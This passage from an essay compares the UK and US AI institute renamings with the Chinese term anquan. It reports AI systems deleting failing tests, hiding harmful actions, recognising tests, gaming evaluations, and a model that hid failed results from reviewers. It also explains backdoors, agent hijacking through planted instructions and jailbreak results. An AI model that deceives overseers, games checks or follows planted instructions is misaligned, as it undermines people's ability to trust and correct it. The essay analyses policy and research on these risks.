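# From "AI safety" to "AI security": the 2025 renaming of the UK and US institutes and the Chinese concept of anquan

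## Safety, security and misalignment before the renamings

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, including harm that nobody intends. AI security, in its older technical sense, is protection against people who attack these systems or use them to attack others. The British and American governments each set up an institute to test the most advanced AI models, and both later removed "safety" from the institute's name. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and changed its name again in autumn 2026. Chinese has one word, anquan (安全), for both safety and security, so Western governments may have moved towards the Chinese usage, or may only seem to have. Which of these is true matters for whether Chinese and Western institutions can work together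 on AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

### What engineers mean by the two words

Engineers distinguish safety from security by whether an adversary causes the harm. A lift that falls because its cable wore through is a safety failure, but if somebody filed through the cable, it is a security failure, even though the passengers suffer the same injuries. The distinction is useful in practice because the remedies differ. To guard against wear, the building's owner can fit a thicker cable and an emergency brake, order regular inspections, and estimate the remaining risk from past cable failures. Those failures are a poor guide to the risk of sabotage, since someone who knows the inspection dates can come the day after and disable the brake as well. To guard against sabotage, the owner also needs locks and some idea of who might want to damage the lift.

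Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. This catches accidental errors, but Eve can intercept the message, alter it and attach a new checksum that matches. For Bob to detect this, Alice has to compute the number with a key that only she and Bob hold.

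Applying the distinction to AI, Lin and colleagues define safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. On their account, a security problem requires an asset (such as the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model), an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. Either kind of failure can also lead to the other. For example, if a hacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes, a security breach has caused a safety failure.

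In practice, people never separated the two terms this cleanly. From the mid-2000s, "AI safety" mostly meant keeping a future superhuman AI beneficial to humanity, and it later became an umbrella term. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted malicious use as a safety matter and, as Lin and colleagues note, kept "security" for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code. A terrorist who gets a chatbot to help with a pathogen is therefore a safety problem in the report's terms, but a security problem under the definitions of Lin and colleagues, who class deliberate misuse as a security threat.

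### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system as a tool. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend, without an outside attacker making it do so. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes misalignment from "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as it should. For example, a coding program that crashes halfway through a job has malfunctioned, but one that deletes the tests its code keeps failing, so that the job looks finished, is misaligned in a small way.

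Loss of control is an outcome, and misalignment is only one of its possible causes. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio's group defined it as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents this definition alongside a less demanding one from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An episode that engineers end after a week could count under the European definition but would not count under Bengio's.

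*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Bengio's group had already distinguished "passive" loss of control from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control. It had also divided the active kind by whether someone designed or instructed the system to behave that way, so a malicious person could deliberately cause a loss of control. The term therefore covers both safety and security problems, and a document that uses it does not necessarily refer to misalignment.

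Misalignment resembles a safety problem in that it involves no attacker, and Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives next to software bugs. But their own example of the checksum counts against this classification, because a checksum works only where errors do not respond to it, and some AI systems respond to the checks on them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They still put loss of control under "malfunctions", in the same chapter as ordinary unreliability and apart from malicious use.

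In early 2025, researchers including Xu Wei of Tsinghua University ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 leading language models acting as agents in high-stakes situations such as wars and pandemics. According to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, many of the models chose harmful actions without a malicious prompt and then tried to cover them up, and models that reasoned better were often more prone to deception. These were simulations, and a model that lies in one need not have any lasting aim. But for people designing checks, such a model resembles a dishonest employee more than a faulty component, because in security terms it is both the asset and the adversary.

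Part of the confusion comes from conflating what causes the harm with who or what needs protection, although the two vary independently.

| Case | What causes the harm | Who or what needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | An adversary | The model and its owner |
| A criminal prepares a cyberattack with a chatbot | A person using the system as a tool | The public, or a state |
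| A medical chatbot gives wrong advice | A malfunction | The patient |
| An AI agent hides its actions from its operators | The system's own behaviour | The operators, and possibly everyone |

Lin and colleagues define safety as protecting people from the system and security as protecting the system from people, so the terms differ in both what is protected and what it is protected from. Misuse fits neither definition neatly, because it involves an adversary but the victim is the public. "National security" specifies only what is protected. A misaligned system could endanger a state with no foreign power involved, so a government that speaks of security may mean to include misalignment or may have only adversaries in mind.

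### Two institutes and a network

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, as the technology secretary explained to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). She wrote on 2 November 2023, the closing day of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union had endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which identified substantial risk in "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China had therefore endorsed a text that covered misalignment fifteen months before the first renaming.

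The mandate was broad. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) the UK government gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and added: "Both AI safety and security are in scope." It planned early evaluations in four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning help that a model could give to malicious actors in fields such as cybercrime, biology and chemistry;
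- societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy;
- system safety and security, chiefly whether a model's safeguards hold against determined attackers;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The institute would neither regulate AI nor certify any system as safe. Its remit included bias, which is a little odd because the UK government had argued in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that existing international and domestic processes could best deal with misinformation and discrimination. Bias was at the edge of the summit's remit, which made it easy to drop from the institute's later.

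The American institute also dates from November 2023. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to carry out duties under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute began operating in early 2024. Its May 2024 strategy covered the science of AI safety and the spread of good practice, and was limited to advanced systems. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) put the British budget at about £50 million a year, when most other institutes had around $10 million. The paper also warned that organisations differed on whether "AI safety" included ethics and bias.

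Even before the renamings, much of what the two institutes did under the name of safety was security work by an engineer's definition. The American institute's early output included guidance on misuse of powerful models. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering its biological, cyber and software capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. Time reported that testers could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards. None of this was a test for misalignment as such. The same week, the American institute became chair of a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the taskforce's fields as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, critical infrastructure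 and conventional military capabilities.

China did not join the international network that followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which envisaged a network "among key partners". China did not sign it, nor did it back the next day's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which many more countries supported. According to a U.S. Department of Commerce release, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, wanted "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. By the time the network first met, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy took part only through the EU. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the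 meeting in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not write the "rules of the road".

China's absence was a choice, though practical obstacles contributed to it. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out that China had no official national institute to send, and that existing members, especially the United States, worried about Chinese misuse of AI. They proposed associate status for the Chinese government, or observer status for particular laboratories and scholars. The British hosts had similarly invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings at Bletchley. Adan and colleagues also thought that methods for testing national-security risks might have to be shared only among institutes whose governments already shared intelligence, which would have excluded many of the network's members as well.

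Raimondo did not rule out Chinese scientists. Asked before the meeting what every country should want to avoid, she named AI in nuclear weapons and in bioterrorism, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* (2024). Bioterrorism is plainly misuse, and neither example concerns a system with its own goals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised loss of control on a panel in San Francisco, but the network's agreed priorities were synthetic content, testing foundation models and assessing the risks of advanced systems.

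### The Paris summit

The AI summits were already shifting away from safety before the American election of 2024. That autumn, CSIS noted that the Seoul summit had put innovation and inclusiveness on the agenda and that the Paris summit would reportedly treat safety as one of five topics. France called the Paris meeting, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit.

JD Vance, the new US vice president, told the delegates he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Nover 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*), but allowed that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window" (Hodges 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). His main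 target was regulation, especially the European kind. Although he disparaged the word "safety", he spoke at some length about what engineers would call security, accusing hostile foreign powers of using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and promising to block them (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

More than 60 signatories backed the summit's closing declaration, including China, India, Japan and the EU, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain's stated reasons differed from Vance's. A spokesperson told the BBC in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the "harder questions around national security". Downing Street spoke of a balance between "opportunity and security" and denied following Washington.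 "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with.

China joined this agreement although it was not part of the network of institutes. It sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative, after sending a vice minister to Bletchley. Three days after the summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference.

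## What "security" means in the British renaming

The British government explained the institute's new name in three texts within ten days, which differ in how broadly they use the word "security". On 14 February 2025 it issued a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle gave a speech in Munich the same day, which the government published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology.

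### The three texts of February 2025

The press release deals almost entirely with people who use AI to do harm. The government wrote that the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and gave as examples chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle promised protection from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". Each of these risks involves an adversary, so someone who read only the press release could fairly conclude that Britain had adopted the engineer's sense of security and dropped misalignment from the institute's job.

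In Munich, Kyle listed the same weapons and crimes, but he also spoke of "risks to our people, their way of life, and the sovereignty and stability" beneath it. The wording is broad enough to cover both a misaligned system and a terrorist. He said the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. Losing oversight and control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), "would be catastrophic", he said, and had to be avoided "at all costs".

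When the UK government founded the institute in 2023, it said "some experts" feared that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". Kyle went further and stated this concern as the government's own view on the day he removed "safety" from the institute's name.

He was more cautious in his letter to Onwurah. He repeated that risks could come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not afford to ignore them, but he left out artificial general intelligence and the word "catastrophic". UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the written statement that ministers made to both Houses that day, contains the same passage and adds a sentence calling the institute "critical to this mission".

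| Subject | Press release | Munich speech | Letter to Onwurah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Included | Included | Included |
| Defence laboratory as a partner | Included | Included | Included |
| Testing models from any country | Absent | Included | Included |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, with a note on who handles bias instead |
| Risks from the models themselves | Absent | Included | Included |
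| Loss of human control, by name | Absent | Included | Absent |

The letter and the written statement are the best guide to the mandate, because a minister used them to tell Parliament what a public body would do. Both mention misalignment, so its absence from the press release looks like a choice of emphasis. Kyle's explanation of the new name suggests a reason for that choice. He said in Munich that the name brought the government into line with what "most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing", and most people are probably more familiar with fraud and cyberattacks than with misalignment.

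### What the renaming added

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make sexual images of children. Kyle said reports of such images to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes them, had quadrupled in a year. Earlier that month, the government had announced it would ban AI tools optimised for making these images.

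The institute also drew closer to the defence and intelligence services. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help it assess what advanced models could contribute to dual-use science (research with civilian and military applications). The other named partners were the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and "the national security community". It is hard to tell how much of this was new, because the press release describes the defence partnership in the future tense, but ten days later Kyle told Onwurah that the two organisations already "collaborate closely".

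Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (anyone can download and run an open model). He probably had Chinese models chiefly in mind, though he named no country. He had opened the speech with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had surprised the industry a few weeks earlier, and he praised American companies for taking security risks seriously just before he gave the instruction. The results would go to Britain's allies but not to the public.

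The AI Security Institute has since published some results of this kind. By October 2026 its home page featured a comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### Whether the work changed

Kyle said in the press release, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change." The release also announced a new team, new partners and a list of subjects the institute would not pursue. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security", and the statement to Parliament refers to priorities the staff "have always focussed on". These claims are partly right, since much of the institute's early testing was security work, but its 2023 plan also covered bias,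 and the mandate changed on that subject.

Misalignment remained part of the AI Security Institute's remit. Its mission statement lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the solutions it works on. Safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Alignment research tries to make a system pursue what its developers intend, and control research looks for ways to limit the damage if that fails and the system works against them. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment and control research. It began with £15 million, and its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The sum is modest, a little under a third of CSIS's earlier estimate of the institute's annual budget, and the partners supplied part of it. Even so, the decision to start the fund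 strongly suggests that the government did not want to drop the subject.

Since the renaming, the AI Security Institute has continued to study oversight of AI and some of AI's effects on society. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and how well today's oversight methods would work as models improve. It also ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*, and agreed with Microsoft to study "societal resilience" along with dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

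Much of the institute's public output is nonetheless cyber research. In spring 2026 it posted an evaluation of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a study of how quickly such abilities were growing. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute had found the length of cyber task a model could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Even this work has some bearing on misalignment, because a system that can break into computers without help could do more damage if it stopped following instructions.

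The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public survey of its results, also supports Kyle's position. It brings together two years of testing, from November 2023, in fields that matter to "national security and public safety". The series continues without a break through February 2025, which suggests that the change of name did not interrupt the testing.

Spending would be a stronger test of whether priorities moved, but the published figures are not detailed enough to apply it. The Prime Minister's Office announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026) cites £500 million in that autumn's Budget, on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. The £500 million pays for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Neither sum is the institute's own budget, and neither shows how much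 goes to research on misalignment. Similarly, the institute has over 100 technical employees, but that total does not show how many work on alignment and how many on crime.

### Defence, bias and the government's replies

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, objected to the turn towards defence. She saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was preparing to use frontier AI in its military and security services. She argued that these systems have cyber vulnerabilities of their own, and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from models trained on it. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared that "under the banner of security" it would scrutinise the systems superficially and clear them for use too early.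 She wanted them evaluated the way engineers evaluate safety-critical equipment, and independently of partnerships with industry.

The government's stated purpose for the partnership addresses part of this concern. The defence laboratory was to help assess the risks of frontier AI, and nothing in the February texts commits the armed forces to buying any. On independence, however, the government takes nearly the opposite position to Khlaaf's. Ministers told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships with the companies". The press release that announced the renaming also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked forward to exploring how its assistant Claude could help government agencies. Britain was testing a company's models while exploring their use in public services. This is the kind of arrangement Khlaaf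 warned about, though it does not show that any test was lenient.

The institute's closeness to industry predates the renaming. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute originated in a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The companies knew their products better than anyone else, so they were bound to be useful to the institute, which also depended on their cooperation for access to unreleased models.

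The other main objection concerned bias. A system that treats loan applicants unfairly harms people without any attacker, so it is a safety problem by the engineer's definition, and such unfairness is already happening. The government had accepted that these harms were part of the institute's remit. The institute's 2023 founding document mentions chatbots that promoted "skewed or radical views" and gave biased advice. In the critics' view, the renamed institute protects the state and the public from rare disasters, while nobody with comparable expertise tests for everyday harms.

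Kyle replied that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He pointed Onwurah to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports combined technical and social solutions to bias and discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system does what its supplier claims. In Munich he gave a different reason, saying that the institute's staff were "not politicians – nor should they be", and should not decide what counts as bias. This argument has some merit, since people disagree about what fair treatment requires in a way that they do not about nerve agents. But the institute could measure whether a model gives different answers to men and women without settling that disagreement, and the programmes Kyle named do not obviously provide a large technical team that sees powerful models before the public does, as the institute does.

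Kyle mentioned freedom of speech alongside bias in all three texts, but the two cases differ. The 2023 plan had included no work on what people may say, so he gave up no existing research by excluding the subject. He was probably reassuring people who suspected the institute of censorship.

### Testing without legal powers

By 2026 the argument over the institute had moved from its name to its powers. It has no legal right to see any model. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful ones. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urged the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to keep that promise. Ritchie argued that the case for regulation had rested on hypothetical capabilities in 2024, but that Anthropic's Mythos model had since uncovered thousands of unknown security vulnerabilities.

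That September the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute lost access for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. They recommend that it rely less on early access and do more to support British testing firms and develop verification methods, where it has an advantage because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

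Their advice is a sensible precaution, but it would not replace what the institute lost during those 17 days. Outsiders can test a model after release, but by then users already have access to any dangerous capability, and the developer may have been running the model internally for months. British law could require companies to share models they sell in Britain. It is much less certain that it could reach a model that an American company uses only internally if the American government objected.

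On 7 September Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, asking him to urgently arrange a meeting it had first requested in July. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. An Anthropic safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, had just estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". British ministers were by then using that phrase for nearly every kind of danger.

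On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set out the government's answer in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four men for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little, he said, because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison is apt but incomplete. Britain in the 1820s had no inspectors to enforce its factory laws. The institute already has more than a hundred experts, but no law gives them a right of entry. Narayan did promise to "legislate wherever necessary", and he told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

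The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published that day, committed the government to exploring how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against emerging AI risks, including "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government would also look at how companies and operators could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Meanwhile, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

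The bill is the clearest British example of the wider sense of "security". It exists to protect services such as hospitals and water companies from attack, but the government proposed to use it against systems that escape oversight with no attacker involved. The bill does not fully suit that purpose. As the Prime Minister's Office later described it, the bill tightens the rules for essential services, brings in data centres and managed IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The description does not mention AI developers, and an agent that hides its mistakes from its own operators has not attacked anybody in the ordinary sense. Unless the government changes the wording, an operator could have a serious case of misalignment and no duty to report it.

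### The letter to the prime minister

In May 2026 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said the speed of the technology relative to governments kept her up at night, according to The Star. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham with a similar worry. His office published the four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day, after he had read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of Commons committee chairs.

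The letter is about AI companies using AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the session, in which Byrne, a Labour MP, asked about loss of control. In the passages Burnham read out, the directors described evidence that this use of AI was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain whether AI could come to build more capable AI without any human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

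The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains the mechanism. More capable AI can do more research, and that research can produce more capable AI. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. But as AI systems do a larger share of the work, each generation shapes the next more, and there may be less time to measure capabilities and test precautions. The primer also acknowledges that progress could slow.

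Much of the letter concerns misalignment directly. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes de Zoete and the research director, Nate Burnikell, as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They supported this with an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra:

- The model hid failed results from reviewers.
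- When the institute used it to review transcripts, it missed 19 per cent of known safety violations.
- It missed 51 per cent when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning that accompanied the behaviour under review.
- In 85 per cent of runs it suspected that somebody was testing it.

The last result is awkward for an institute that has mainly produced evaluations since 2023, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. The figures for missed violations matter because companies increasingly rely on AI to monitor other AI, which produces far more output than people can read. These results cover one model in test conditions, but they show that in late 2026 the institute was studying whether models deceive their overseers, a different kind of risk from the chemical weapons and fraud in the press release.

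Twenty-one months after Kyle dropped the word "safety", the government was also using it again to talk about misalignment. The directors wrote that current "safety techniques" have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's office said he would put "AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda" when Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027, with the aim of agreeing a "Manchester Compact". The office used "security" mainly for the institute's name and for cyber defence.

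Burnham proposed four principles for the compact: that people keep control of AI at every level, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public good. He also offered the institute's expertise to "other countries", whereas Kyle had spoken of sharing results with allies. The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

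The third principle again raises the question of access. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would agree, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that some people in the leading companies were themselves worried and thought governments needed to intervene. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but the measures his office listed that day gave the institute no power to compel them.

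## What the American renamings put in place of "safety"

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name less than four months earlier. The new American name contains neither word, but the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses "security" and related words about ten times. It uses "safety" only in the institute's old name.

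Lutnick complained that national security had long served as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. Two sentences later he promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". He did not say which regulations he meant, and the AI companies had cooperated with the old institute voluntarily. He evidently objected to what other people had done in the name of national security, since most of the work he gave the centre is also based on national security.

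### The six tasks

| Task | Whose AI systems | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for secure AI and help industry develop voluntary standards | Any | Weaknesses in the systems |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and test for dangerous capabilities | Those of developers who agree | Cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Compare capabilities, track the use of foreign AI and assess international competition | American and adversaries' | The American lead |
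| Look for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" | Adversaries' | Backdoors and covert behaviour |
| Develop tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Any | National security |
| Represent American interests abroad | American | Foreign regulation, and who sets the standards |

Lutnick told the centre to focus its tests of dangerous capabilities on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not define "demonstrable", but the natural reading is a danger that a tester can show with an existing model, for example by getting it to write a working exploit. In the summer of 2025, misuse fit that standard much better than loss of control, for which the evidence came largely from simulations.

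The task also concerns capabilities, meaning what a model can do when asked. This fits misalignment poorly, because misalignment is mostly about what a model does without being asked. But Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as", so the centre could add another risk once somebody had demonstrated it.

Much of this continued the old institute's work on misuse. Its taskforce continued after the renaming and, according to NIST, had members from more than ten government agencies by May 2026. The Biden administration had already presented the taskforce as a way to stop adversaries "misusing American innovation to undermine national security".

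The attention to competition was new. Lutnick wanted to know how widely foreign AI was spreading, so even a Chinese model with no dangerous capabilities would interest the centre if enough people used it. He also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". In this he was following President Donald Trump, whose executive order that January made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). But a technical standard becomes international only when other countries adopt it, and announcing dominance as the aim could make their agreement harder to win.

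Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, took the renaming as a sign of a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". He was right about competitiveness but probably overstated the shift away from long-term risk, since the old institute had published mainly on misuse and very little on the long term.

### "Covert, malicious behavior"

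The task of evaluating adversaries' systems includes looking for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has trained into a model. For example, a coding model might normally write sound code but leave a hole that an intruder could use when a prompt mentions a particular government agency. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor because testers do not know what triggers it.

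Apart from the word "malicious", this is close to a description of serious misalignment. A tester would have trouble distinguishing a model with a backdoor from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. In both cases the outputs look normal most of the time, and the tester has to search for the conditions that change them. The difference is that someone intended the backdoor, while the misalignment was an accident.

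Lutnick asked the centre to look for covert behaviour in adversaries' systems, but he did not ask it to check American ones, although an American model could acquire such behaviour by accident in training or from an attacker who tampered with the training data. If the centre learned to find hidden triggers in a Chinese model, it could run the same search on an American one, but his list of requests does not include this. British ministers had told Parliament in February that risks could come from the models themselves. Lutnick did not mention this possibility in his statement.

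The centre's later research went slightly beyond his list. A NIST post on agent hijacking described how attackers can make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser or an email account) take "unintended, harmful actions", such as sending out a user's private data. The attacker plants instructions in an email, website or piece of code that the agent reads while it works, and the agent fails to distinguish them from its user's instructions. The quoted phrase could also describe misalignment, but the remedy for hijacking is to make the agent harder to fool.

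Another post on the centre's research blog, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", comes closer to the subject of misalignment. It is still featured on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page since its second renaming. Cheating of this kind is misalignment on a small scale, so the centre has dealt with misalignment at least as a measurement problem, since a score means little if the model cheated to get it. The UK institute has been much more open in taking up the larger question of whether a model would deceive the people who run it.

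### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre published its best-known work under the new mandate on 30 September 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan, released that July, had directed it to evaluate China's most advanced models, and it began with DeepSeek's. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some of them public and others that it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

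The DeepSeek and American models differed most in their resistance to attack. In the hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the centre used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

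The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini also cost 35 per cent less on average for the same results, despite DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness.

The centre also tested the models' political statements and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one dataset, V3.1 followed such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. A standards agency was measuring this because the American government was treating a model's political statements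 as a matter of national security, as Lutnick's phrase "malign foreign influence" indicates.

The evaluation is open to several objections on method:

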